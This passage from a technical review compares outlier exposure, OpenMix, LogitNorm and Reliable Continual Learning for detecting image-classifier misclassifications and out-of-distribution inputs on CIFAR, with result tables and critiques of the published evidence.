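
Energy, KNN and the Δ scores use the trained network as it is, whereas outlier exposure (OE) changes the training by adding photographs from classes the network isn't meant to recognize. OE is among the strongest methods for OOD detection, but it makes the ranking of correct predictions above errors less accurate, most clearly on CIFAR-100. OpenMix trains on the same outlier photographs with different labels. It improves misclassification detection, but the gain in ranking is modest, and it loses most of OE's advantage in OOD detection.

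### How OE trains a network

Normal training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. OE adds a penalty for the outlier photographs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\text{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,f(\tilde x))\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of softmax probabilities, $\tilde x$ is an outlier, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If a three-class network outputs logits of 4, 2 and 1 for an outlier, the penalty is 0.74, and it falls to zero when the logits are equal.

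The derivative of the penalty with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $f_k - 1/K$, so training lowers the logit of any class whose probability exceeds $1/K$ and raises the others. The penalty encourages the network to separate known from unknown classes, but it does not depend on whether the network labels a known image correctly.

In the OpenMix paper, Zhu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 and used 300,000 random photographs that include none of the CIFAR classes.

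### What OE does to clean errors

They trained the same three architectures as before, with and without OE, and used the MSP as the score in both cases. The figures are averages over three runs on clean test data, with AUROC and FPR95 in percent and AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Dataset and network | AUROC: normal | AUROC: OE | AURC: normal | AURC: OE | FPR95: normal | FPR95: OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
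| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90.13 | 90.02 | 9.52 | 10.10 | 43.33 | 46.89 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.14 | 93.09 | 4.76 | 4.83 | 30.15 | 38.78 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 93.14 | 91.44 | 5.66 | 8.23 | 38.64 | 45.86 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 84.91 | 83.81 | 89.05 | 103.06 | 65.65 | 71.11 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 88.50 | 86.36 | 46.84 | 58.05 | 56.64 | 62.96 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.20 | 84.25 | 66.11 | 86.96 | 62.79 | 70.39 |

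On CIFAR-100, AUROC falls by 1.1 to 2.1 points, well beyond the spread between runs. Energy lowers AUROC more on the same dataset, by 3.5 to 8.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC differences for ResNet110 and WideResNet are too small to be meaningful.

FPR95 gets worse in every row, even for WideResNet on CIFAR-10, where it rises by 8.6 points while AUROC barely changes. This can happen if OE lowers the network's confidence on some difficult images that it classifies correctly. The threshold must then drop to keep accepting 95% of correct predictions, which lets more errors through, while better ranking elsewhere can offset the effect on AUROC. The network makes about 410 errors on the 10,000 test images, so a rise of 8.6 points means roughly 35 more accepted errors if OE leaves accuracy unchanged.

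That last condition also matters for AURC. Zhu and colleagues don't report accuracy with these figures, so part of the rise in AURC could come from extra errors.

Cen and colleagues, a separate group, trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 with the same kind of outlier photographs. They found that OE separated correct from wrong predictions about as well as normal training, or worse. Accuracy was 73.28% without OE and 73.54% with it, so extra errors can't explain that result. This supports the direction of the finding, but since the result was "comparable or worse", the effect could be very small.

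In the same experiment, OE raised AUROC from 84.90% to 88.78% on the combined task, where correct predictions must be separated from both errors and TinyImageNet pictures. About 79% of the failures in that test were OOD pictures, so better OOD detection alone could account for the gain. If the AUROC for errors stayed at its earlier 85.68%, the AUROC for OOD pictures must have risen from 84.69% to about 89.6%.

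Other studies find that OE lowers accuracy. In Cen and colleagues' experiment with pretrained weights, accuracy fell from 86.44% to 85.43%. In *Generalized Outlier Exposure*, Koo, Choi and Hwang (2024) describe lower accuracy on known classes as a general problem of OE and its variants, and propose a version meant to avoid it.

The largest losses appear under covariate shift. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds, using TIN-597 images as outliers. They tested it on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on STL-10 and CINIC-10, which have the same classes. OE lowered accuracy by over 10% across these datasets. They argue that training a network to be uncertain about a broad range of images makes it generalise worse. They did not measure how well the network ranked its errors, but the lower accuracy would leave a user with more errors to catch.

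### Lower confidence and tighter classes

Zhu and colleagues offer two connected explanations. One is that OE lowers confidence on correct predictions, which they observed with WideResNet on CIFAR-10.

Outlier exposure harms misclassification detection when it lowers confidence unevenly, so that some correct predictions rank below errors. If two correct predictions have an MSP of 0.95 and 0.90 and an error has 0.70, subtracting 0.1 from all three leaves AUROC unchanged. But if the second correct prediction falls to 0.65 and the error only to 0.68, the error ranks above it. A correctly classified photo of a cat from a strange angle could easily lose confidence this way, because its features may resemble those of animals among the outliers.

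The other explanation concerns the features. Zhu and colleagues define feature space uniformity (FSU) as

$$\text{FSU} = \frac{\pi_{\text{intra}}}{\pi_{\text{inter}}}$$

where $\pi_{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance between two images of the same class and $\pi_{\text{inter}}$ is the average distance between class means. A low value indicates tight classes that lie far apart. This helps OOD detection, because it leaves more empty space for unfamiliar pictures. But misclassified pictures lie much closer to the correct ones, so squeezing a class can push the two groups together. Zhu and colleagues compare this to label smoothing, which also erases information about how hard each picture is.

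Zhu and colleagues measured a lower FSU with OE than with normal training, and a higher one with OpenMix. These results fit the explanation but don't establish the cause. FSU averages over whole classes, in which correct predictions far outnumber errors, so it doesn't show where the errors lie. It can also fall without any class becoming tighter, because it divides the within-class distance by the distance between class means. For example, if the within-class distance stays at 4 while the distance between class means grows from 10 to 16, FSU drops from 0.40 to 0.25. Zhu and colleagues report in their supplement that OE noticeably increased the distance between class means.

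In the supplement, Zhu and colleagues also argue that FSU can be too high as well as too low, and that the best range is somewhat higher for detecting errors than for OOD detection. They computed FSU for seven training methods and found the results consistent with this account. But unless the best range is known in advance, the account can fit almost any outcome, because a harmful method with a high FSU would count as too dispersed. A stronger test would be to pull the classes together without using outliers, keep accuracy the same, and measure the change in AUROC. In the OpenMix experiments, FSU changes only when the training data and labels also change.

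### OpenMix step by step

OpenMix changes both the outlier images and their labels. It works as follows:

1. Add one output to the network for a reject class. A CIFAR-10 network then has eleven outputs.
2. At each training step, draw a batch of ID images and an equally large batch of outliers.
3. Draw a mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and blend each ID image $x$ with an outlier $\tilde x$, pixel by pixel:

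$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\tilde x$$

4. Label the blend with probability $\lambda$ for the class of the ID image and $1-\lambda$ for the reject class.
5. Minimise the usual cross-entropy on the unblended ID images plus $\gamma$ times the cross-entropy on the blends. On CIFAR, $\gamma$ is 1.
6. At test time, leave out the reject class. The network predicts the most probable of the original classes, and the MSP over those classes is the confidence score.

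The weight comes from a Beta(10, 10) distribution, which is symmetric around 0.5. More than 90% of weights fall between 0.3 and 0.7, so most blends are hard to recognise.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.7, the ID image shows a cat and the outlier shows a guitar. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the first and 100 in the second becomes 170. The label is 0.7 for cat, 0.3 for reject and zero for the nine other classes, so the loss on this blend is

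$$-0.7\log f_{\text{cat}} - 0.3\log f_{\text{reject}}$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to cat and 0.3 to reject. It is 1.39 when the network assigns 0.99 to cat and 0.01 to reject. Training therefore lowers the network's confidence when a cat is only partly visible.

An OE-style uniform label would spread the 0.3 over all ten known classes, so cat would get 0.73 and each other class, such as truck, would get 0.03. OpenMix assigns the 0.3 to the extra class instead, so the network isn't trained to give a picture of a cat some probability of being a truck.

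### The reject class matters more than the mixing

Zhu and colleagues also tested the reject class without mixing, and mixing with uniform labels instead of a reject class. The table compares the AUROC for clean errors, in percent, of these two variants, OE and the full method.

| Dataset and network | No outliers | Unmixed, uniform label (OE) | Mixed, uniform label | Unmixed, reject class | Mixed, reject class (OpenMix) |
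|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90.13 | 90.02 | 87.13 | 91.15 | 92.09 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.14 | 93.09 | 90.71 | 93.95 | 94.81 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 93.14 | 91.44 | 87.76 | 93.07 | 93.57 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 84.91 | 83.81 | 82.51 | 85.53 | 85.83 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 88.50 | 86.36 | 86.24 | 88.08 | 89.06 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.20 | 84.25 | 84.09 | 86.78 | 87.45 |

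Whether mixing helps depends on the label. Mixing lowers AUROC in all six rows when the labels are uniform and raises it in all six when there is a reject class. Replacing the uniform label with a reject class helps in every row, with or without mixing.

This is better evidence about cause than the FSU measurements, because the two kinds of mixed outlier differ only in their labels. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, changing the label raises AUROC from 87.13% to 92.09%. The comparison between OE and the unmixed reject class is less exact, because the OE penalty had a weight of 0.5 and OpenMix's extra term had a weight of 1. Even so, the uniform label looks like the main source of the harm, though it is unclear whether it acts by compressing the features.

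The reject class alone is not a good replacement for normal training. It lowered accuracy in all six settings, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet110, AUROC rose slightly, but accuracy fell from 73.30% to 71.44% and AURC worsened from 89.05 to 94.31. Zhu and colleagues attribute the limited benefit to the large gap between unmixed outliers and real misclassifications. Adding mixing raised accuracy above that of normal training.

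Zhu and colleagues also argue theoretically that OpenMix places more training examples in regions where standard training has few. In one dimension, suppose a class follows N(0, 1) and the blends follow an equal mixture of N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1). Combining the class and the blends in equal parts more than triples the density at $x = 3$, from 0.0044 to 0.0157. They prove a general version of this result for normal distributions.

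The theorem concerns only where the blended images fall, so it applies equally to blends with uniform labels, and those made the ranking worse in every test. More examples in sparse regions may be useful, but the theorem can't explain why OpenMix succeeds where blending with uniform labels fails.

### How much of the gain is better ranking?

OpenMix raises AUROC in all six settings, by 0.4 to 2.0 points. The smallest gain, with DenseNet on CIFAR-10, is within the variation between runs. FPR95 also improves in all six settings. It falls from 30.15% to 22.08% with WideResNet on CIFAR-10, but only from 62.79% to 62.22% with DenseNet on CIFAR-100.

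The AURC gains look more impressive, but OpenMix also improves the classifier's accuracy. RegMixup, which blends pairs of training images, is a useful comparison because its accuracy is within 0.4 points of OpenMix's in every setting.

| Dataset and network | AURC: normal | AURC: RegMixup | AURC: OpenMix | Accuracy: normal | Accuracy: RegMixup | Accuracy: OpenMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 9.52 | 7.88 | 6.31 | 94.30 | 95.10 | 94.98 |
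| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 4.76 | 3.36 | 2.32 | 95.91 | 97.10 | 97.16 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 5.66 | 5.20 | 4.68 | 94.78 | 95.50 | 95.51 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 89.05 | 75.76 | 73.84 | 73.30 | 76.15 | 75.77 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 46.84 | 40.36 | 39.61 | 80.76 | 82.50 | 82.63 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 66.11 | 55.81 | 53.83 | 76.96 | 78.68 | 78.97 |

RegMixup achieves about half of OpenMix's AURC reduction on CIFAR-10 and 84% to 90% of it on CIFAR-100, even though its AUROC is lower than that of normal training in five of the six settings. Most of OpenMix's AURC gain on CIFAR-100 therefore probably comes from higher accuracy. At almost equal accuracy, OpenMix still has a higher AUROC than RegMixup, by 1.6 to 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 to 1.0 points on CIFAR-100.

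A variant that uses CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another instead of blending them, gives more evidence that ranking improves. With WideResNet on CIFAR-100, accuracy was almost the same as with normal training (80.94% against 80.76%), but AUROC rose from 88.50% to 89.16% and AURC fell from 46.84 to 43.22. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose to 93.45%, even though accuracy fell from 94.30% to 93.73%.

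The strength of the mixing, which the parameter $\alpha$ of the Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution controls, seems to affect accuracy more than ranking. At 0.1, most blends are almost entirely one image or the other, while at 20 they are close to half and half. As Zhu and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 20 with ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, AUROC stayed between 91.9% and 92.5%, but accuracy rose from 92.76% to 95.12% and AURC improved from 9.30 to 5.96.

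OpenMix's results with VGG-16 need more caution. On CIFAR-100, its AURC is 73.44, compared with 113.23 for the MSP. The baseline figure comes from an earlier paper by another group, and the AURC and excess AURC together imply accuracies of about 74% for OpenMix and 67% for the baseline. This seven-point gap is far larger than OpenMix produced with any other network, so differences in the training recipes may explain part of it.

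FMFP, the flat-minima method described earlier, also improves the ranking, and it uses no outlier images. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 94.07% with ResNet110 and 95.71% with WideResNet, compared with 92.09% and 94.81% for OpenMix. Adding OpenMix to FMFP improved AURC from 5.33 to 3.94 with ResNet110 and from 2.28 to 1.70 with WideResNet. With WideResNet, though, AUROC rose by only 0.19 points while accuracy rose from 96.55% to 97.33%, so higher accuracy again accounts for much of the AURC improvement.

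### Do the outliers need to be real photographs?

Zhu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with other outliers: CIFAR-100 photographs, Gaussian noise, noise made of random positive and negative values, and computer-generated blobs. Even Gaussian noise gave a notable improvement over normal training, although real photographs worked better.

This weakens the objection that OpenMix needs a large auxiliary dataset, since anyone can generate noise. It also makes the original motivation look less important. Zhu and colleagues presented outliers as counterexamples that teach a network what a class is not, such as that a person in a suit isn't necessarily an adult, but random noise contains no such information. A simpler explanation is that training on partly hidden objects with softened labels teaches the network to be less confident when the evidence is weak.

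The outliers must still be a suitable distance from the training data. As Zhu and colleagues moved the blends closer to the ID images, the benefit grew and then shrank. A blend that is almost entirely a cat image presumably does little to lower the network's confidence.

On larger images, OpenMix detected misclassifications better than the baseline in all three experiments. Each experiment used a ResNet-50 trained on a random set of 100, 200 or 500 ImageNet classes. The outliers came from an equal number of other ImageNet classes, and $\gamma$ was 0.5.

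These tests show that the method isn't limited to 32×32-pixel images. However, the outliers came from the same collection as the training images and probably resembled them in style and quality, which favoured the method. A hospital with a set of tissue slides may not have such a similar source of outliers. The experiments also used at most half of ImageNet's classes.

### OpenMix gives up much of OE's OOD detection

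Zhu and colleagues call OpenMix a unified method for detecting both kinds of failure. It is better at detecting OOD images than the MSP of a normally trained network, but OE does much better. The table gives the FPR95, here the share of OOD images accepted, averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Training data and network | Normal training | OpenMix | OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 51.69% | 39.72% | 5.28% |
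| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 40.83% | 16.86% | 3.49% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 48.60% | 32.75% | 5.25% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 81.68% | 74.66% | 59.85% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 77.53% | 68.87% | 49.02% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 77.03% | 66.63% | 53.03% |

With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, even the energy score on a normally trained network accepts only 33.98% of OOD images, fewer than OpenMix does. FMFP, which uses no outlier data, accepts 39.50%, about the same as OpenMix.

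The choice between OE and OpenMix therefore depends on which failures a system encounters. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, OE accepts 46.89% of errors and 5.28% of OOD images, while OpenMix accepts 39.63% of errors and 39.72% of OOD images. OE accepts fewer failures in total when OOD images make up more than about 17% of all failures, or about 32% on CIFAR-100. These two percentages are rough because the detection thresholds for the two tasks differ slightly and the networks may make different numbers of errors. But they show that OpenMix suits a system that rarely encounters unknown classes, and that OE's harm to error detection can be acceptable when unknown classes are more common.

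OE's advantage may shrink when the unknown classes look unlike the training outliers. Li and colleagues found that OE improved OOD detection on most of their datasets but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look very different from photographs. Kim and colleagues tried to limit this kind of advantage in their benchmark. They used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to remove auxiliary classes too similar to the known ones, and kept the auxiliary images separate from the OOD test sets.

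An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that OpenMix's reject class, which the method ignores at test time, would be unreliable as an OOD detector. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

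### Later tests, including one by another group

Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *TrustLoRA*, compared OE and OpenMix on a harder mixture. TrustLoRA shares its first author with the OpenMix paper, so this is a further test by the same researcher, not an independent replication. The failures were misclassified corrupted images and OOD images in roughly equal numbers. At the mildest of three corruption levels, the results were:

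| Training data | AUROC: normal | AUROC: OE | AUROC: OpenMix | AURC: normal | AURC: OE | AURC: OpenMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.49 | 91.73 | 92.45 | 56.04 | 51.24 | 29.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.95 | 87.09 | 86.57 | 163.66 | 149.02 | 134.18 |

OpenMix has the lowest AURC on both datasets, but OE has the higher AUROC on CIFAR-100, including at the other two corruption levels. Much of OpenMix's AURC advantage probably comes from higher accuracy. In the original experiments with ResNet110, OpenMix raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 72.27% to 82.03%, and AUROC for detecting errors on those images from 79.92% to 84.98%. Li and colleagues found that OE lowered accuracy, though they used a different network and different outliers.

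Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran the best independent test in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*. They adapted OpenMix to networks that recognise human actions from video and optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves. All the errors below are on known classes and uncorrupted clips. The last row uses the first dataset again, with different networks for extracting the features.

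| Dataset | AUROC: normal | AUROC: OpenMix | AURC: normal | AURC: OpenMix | Accuracy: normal | Accuracy: OpenMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 88.28 | 90.13 | 29.56 | 24.15 | 86.20 | 87.12 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 76.52 | 78.46 | 115.03 | 112.14 | 74.25 | 74.25 |
| HAC | 89.27 | 87.51 | 42.90 | 35.42 | 82.11 | 83.03 |
| Kinetics-600 | 87.33 | 87.69 | 46.29 | 46.73 | 81.24 | 80.79 |
| HMDB51, other networks | 88.17 | 88.30 | 31.77 | 33.16 | 85.40 | 84.26 |

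EPIC-Kitchens is the most informative row because its two accuracies are identical, which suggests that the 1.9-point rise in AUROC comes from better ranking. The other rows are less consistent. On HMDB51, the AUROC gain almost disappears when the underlying networks change, and lower accuracy worsens AURC. On HAC, AUROC falls while AURC improves, but the published accuracies fit a test set of only about 218 clips, so a few confident errors could account for much of either change.

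These results are weak evidence that OpenMix works outside its original setting. AUROC rises in four of the five rows, but only two of the gains are larger than half a point, and Liu and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs. They also had to adapt OpenMix from images to video, and they compared it with their own method, which did better on all four datasets.

They object to OpenMix's dependence on large outlier collections, and part of their method avoids it. This part swaps some of the features computed from the video with those computed from the motion, then labels the result as a mixture of the true class and an extra outlier class, much as OpenMix labels its blends. On HMDB51, this swapping alone raised AUROC from 88.28% to 90.55%, slightly more than OpenMix did, while accuracy rose by only 0.23 points. If that result holds on other data, the soft label with an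 extra class may be the useful part of OpenMix, and the outlier photographs may be optional.

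## Can a model learn misclassification detection first and OOD detection afterwards?

Reliable Continual Learning (RCL) tries to avoid the trade-off between OE and OpenMix by training a network to detect misclassifications first, then training it for ten more epochs to detect OOD images. This works fairly well on CIFAR-100, where the network keeps most of its ability to detect misclassifications and gains up to nine points of OOD AUROC. But nearly all the evidence comes from one research group, and the ablation suggests that the short second stage matters more than the safeguards RCL adds to it.

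### Two ways to train for error detection

RCL starts from a network trained with one of two methods. Moon and colleagues introduced the older one, correctness ranking loss (CRL), in 2020. The training program records how often the network has classified each training image correctly, and the loss pushes confidence up for images with a better record. For a pair of images $x_i$ and $x_j$, it is

$$L_{\text{CRL}}(x_i, x_j) = \max\big(0,\; -r(c_i,c_j)(\kappa_i - \kappa_j) + |c_i - c_j|\big)$$

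Here $c_i$ is the share of past predictions for image $i$ that were correct, and $\kappa_i$ is the network's confidence in its prediction for that image. The factor $r$ is 1 if $c_i > c_j$, −1 if $c_i < c_j$ and 0 if they are equal.

Suppose the network has classified one image correctly in 90% of epochs and another in 50%. If their confidences are 0.95 and 0.85, the loss is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. It reaches zero when the confidence gap is at least as large as the gap in the records, for example at 0.95 and 0.55. This loss avoids the shortage of training errors that limits the Δ scores, because even if the network classifies every training image correctly by the last epoch, the record still shows which ones it learned late.

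The other method is FMFP (Flat Minima for Failure Prediction), from *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*. It combines two existing techniques. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights $\theta$ a small distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta + \hat\epsilon), \qquad \hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla L(\theta)\rVert_2}$$

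where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights from many points late in training.

Zhu and colleagues reason that a correct prediction can survive small changes in the weights only if it has a wide margin over the other classes. Their mathematical argument bounds the classifier's error rate but doesn't cover how well confidence ranks the errors, so the case for FMFP is mostly empirical. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet110, the AUROC for detecting errors on clean data was 84.91% with normal training, 86.08% with SAM, 86.72% with SWA, 87.38% with SAM and SWA together, and 86.63% with CRL. On CIFAR-10, SAM alone did as well as the combination.

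### LogitNorm improves OOD detection and harms error detection

For the second stage, RCL uses LogitNorm. With ordinary cross-entropy, a network that already classifies an image correctly can lower its loss simply by making all the logits larger. Doubling logits of 4, 2 and 1 raises the top probability from 0.84 to 0.98, although the network has learned nothing new about the image. LogitNorm removes this shortcut by dividing the logit vector $f$ by its length during training:

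$$L_{\text{LN}} = -\log \frac{e^{f_y/(\tau \lVert f \rVert)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i/(\tau \lVert f \rVert)}}$$

where $y$ is the true class. Doubling every logit now leaves the loss unchanged. With $\tau$ at 0.04, the value in the experiments below, the vector that enters the softmax always has a length of 25.

*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) reports that the loss cut the average FPR95 for OOD images from 50.41% to 18.57% with a DenseNet, at similar accuracy. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu and colleagues confirmed the benefit but also measured clean errors. These are AUROCs in percent, with the MSP as the score throughout:

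| Dataset and network | Errors: normal | Errors: LogitNorm | OOD: normal | OOD: LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90.13 | 88.82 | 89.85 | 94.29 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.14 | 91.06 | 92.32 | 97.47 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 93.14 | 88.70 | 91.55 | 96.19 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 84.91 | 79.56 | 74.21 | 82.50 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 88.50 | 82.23 | 77.96 | 86.60 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.20 | 78.14 | 76.79 | 82.10 |

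On CIFAR-100, LogitNorm lowers the AUROC for detecting errors by 5.4 to 8.1 points, several times as much as OE does. Lower accuracy doesn't explain this. In the RCL experiments on the same dataset, ResNet110's accuracy was 73.04% without LogitNorm and 73.13% with it, yet AUROC fell from 84.80% to 79.37%.

The cause is less clear. The original paper observes that LogitNorm spreads confidence on ID images smoothly, whereas cross-entropy concentrates it near 1, and presents the smoother spread as an advantage for calibration. But as with label smoothing, a smoother spread doesn't guarantee that misclassified images get the lowest confidence. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) identifies two types of feature collapse in LogitNorm. Collapsed features could make a misclassified image harder to tell from a typical member of the class it resembles,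 but that is a guess, since the paper's aim is better OOD detection.

### Training for both at once

The obvious approach is to add LogitNorm to a method that helps with errors. Zhu and colleagues tried this with ResNet110 before they developed RCL:

| Dataset and training | Errors: AUROC | Errors: AURC | OOD: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal | 90.43 | 8.96 | 89.86 |
| CIFAR-10, CRL | 93.61 | 6.56 | 91.13 |
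| CIFAR-10, CRL + LogitNorm | 91.53 | 8.50 | 91.86 |
| CIFAR-10, FMFP | 94.01 | 5.26 | 94.13 |
| CIFAR-10, FMFP + LogitNorm | 84.12 | 13.29 | 91.38 |
| CIFAR-100, normal | 84.80 | 90.38 | 73.29 |
| CIFAR-100, CRL | 86.92 | 76.93 | 71.97 |
| CIFAR-100, CRL + LogitNorm | 86.00 | 80.42 | 73.97 |
| CIFAR-100, FMFP | 86.86 | 67.91 | 72.91 |
| CIFAR-100, FMFP + LogitNorm | 73.16 | 126.87 | 84.12 |

They call joint training useless and write that CRL with LogitNorm detects errors even worse than normal training does. But in their own results, the combination detects errors better than normal training on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC is 86.00%, against 84.80% for normal training. It also detects OOD images slightly better on both datasets.

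In a second experiment, they trained the same combination on CIFAR-100 with nine values of $1/\tau$ between 10 and 100. They describe its OOD detection as remarkable and its error detection as always worse than with normal training. But one of the nine values is 25, the setting used in the table, where OOD detection is mediocre and error detection is better than with normal training. The two accounts can't both be right about the same training recipe, and nothing in the paper shows which one is.

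FMFP provides much clearer evidence of a conflict. On CIFAR-100, adding LogitNorm to FMFP lowers AUROC for misclassification detection to 73.16%, more than 11 points below normal training and 6 points below LogitNorm alone. On CIFAR-10, the combination is worse than plain FMFP at both tasks.

Zhu and colleagues explain the conflict through average confidence. After normal training, CRL or FMFP, correct predictions have the highest average confidence, followed by OOD images and then errors. After LogitNorm or OE, errors come second and OOD images last. This difference doesn't make the goals incompatible, because a system that accepts only correct predictions has to rank them above both errors and OOD images, whatever the order of those two. The two optimal rules give a better reason to expect a conflict, because joint training uses a single number, the MSP, to reflect both how certain the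 label is and how familiar the image is.

### Switching the loss partway through

Zhu and colleagues then trained ResNet110 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, switching from CRL to LogitNorm partway through. With some switching points, the network was better at both misclassification detection and OOD detection than a normally trained one. However, the best switching point is hard to choose in advance, and OOD detection was still much worse than with LogitNorm alone.

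The order of the two losses may not fully explain the improvement. The standard schedule cuts the learning rate tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150, so after a late switch, LogitNorm can change the weights only in small steps. A useful control would keep CRL running and add LogitNorm at the same late epoch. If that worked equally well, the improvement would come from limiting LogitNorm's effect on the weights rather than from training with the two losses separately.

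### RCL step by step

RCL replaces the switch with a separate round of fine-tuning:

1. Train a network with CRL or FMFP for 200 epochs, or take an existing network that detects its errors well. Call its weights $\theta^*$.
2. Estimate how important each weight is from its Fisher information, $F_i$. This is large if a small change to the weight strongly affects the probability of the correct label.
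3. Fine-tune all the weights for ten epochs on the original training images, using LogitNorm plus a penalty for changing important weights. The learning rate starts at 0.01 and drops tenfold at epoch 7.
4. After every epoch, update a running average of the weights. The final network is the plain average of the starting network and the ten that follow it.

The formulas for steps 2 and 3 are

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y|x;\theta^*)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right], \qquad L = L_{\text{LN}} + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

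Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10,000. If two weights with Fisher values of 0.5 and 0.005 both move by 0.01, the first change adds 0.5 to the loss and the second adds 0.005, so training mostly changes the second weight.

These are the standard forms of the Fisher estimate and of elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017 to stop networks forgetting old tasks. The RCL paper instead puts the exponent in the Fisher formula on the gradient symbol, as $\nabla^2$, which usually means a second derivative, and leaves out the square in the penalty. Without that square, the loss could fall without limit as the weights decreased, so the omission is almost certainly a misprint.

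Zhu and colleagues generally compute Fisher information from cross-entropy, so it identifies the weights that matter for the correct label's probability on training images. This is only a rough guide here, because the weights that keep misclassified test images low in the ranking may be different.

RCL needs no outlier images and adds no parameters to the network, which makes it easier to apply than OE or OpenMix.

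### Results on CIFAR

The table gives the main results on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs. The joint test mixes correct predictions with equal numbers of errors and OOD images.

| Network and training | Accuracy | Errors: AUROC | OOD: AUROC | Joint: AUROC | Joint: AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110, normal | 73.04 | 84.80 | 73.29 | 83.60 | 143.68 |
| ResNet110, LogitNorm | 73.13 | 79.37 | 82.19 | 83.68 | 148.26 |
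| ResNet110, CRL | 73.92 | 86.92 | 71.97 | 84.16 | 139.17 |
| ResNet110, CRL then RCL | 74.04 | 86.14 | 80.95 | 87.73 | 123.90 |
| ResNet110, FMFP | 75.87 | 86.86 | 72.91 | 84.18 | 132.87 |
| ResNet110, FMFP then RCL | 75.71 | 87.11 | 79.12 | 86.75 | 122.69 |
| WRN-28-10, normal | 80.83 | 88.47 | 77.49 | 86.66 | 112.03 |
| WRN-28-10, LogitNorm | 79.25 | 81.57 | 85.11 | 85.80 | 122.90 |
| WRN-28-10, CRL | 80.67 | 88.63 | 76.70 | 86.38 | 111.84 |
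| WRN-28-10, CRL then RCL | 80.26 | 88.46 | 82.24 | 88.79 | 104.33 |
| WRN-28-10, FMFP | 82.05 | 90.09 | 79.85 | 88.38 | 92.64 |
| WRN-28-10, FMFP then RCL | 81.48 | 89.35 | 83.11 | 89.34 | 93.65 |

With ResNet110 and CRL, the second stage lowers AUROC by 0.8 points for errors and raises it by 9.0 points for OOD images. Accuracy hardly changes, so the joint improvement, from 84.16% to 87.73%, comes from better ranking.

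Joint AUROC averages over the two kinds of failure, so we can also use it to calculate the AUROC for separating OOD images from correct predictions alone. This is 89.3% for RCL, 88.0% for LogitNorm and 81.4% for CRL. By this measure, RCL detects OOD images at least as well as LogitNorm, which was designed for that task.

The WideResNet results are weaker. The CRL version of RCL only matches normal training at detecting errors on clean data, with an AUROC of 88.46% against 88.47%, and its AURC for errors is slightly worse (47.46 against 46.49). CRL had barely improved this network, so there was little gain to preserve. Even so, RCL avoids the 6.9-point loss that LogitNorm causes when used from the start. With FMFP, RCL raises joint AUROC by a point but slightly worsens joint AURC, partly because accuracy falls.

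On CIFAR-10, the benefit depends on how well the starting network detects OOD inputs. For a ResNet110 trained with CRL, RCL raises OOD AUROC from 91.13% to 94.33% and leaves error detection unchanged. The WideResNet trained with FMFP already has an OOD AUROC of 96.51%, and RCL adds only 0.3 points.

### Which parts of RCL matter?

Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned the CRL network with parts of the method removed. These results are for CIFAR-100 with ResNet110:

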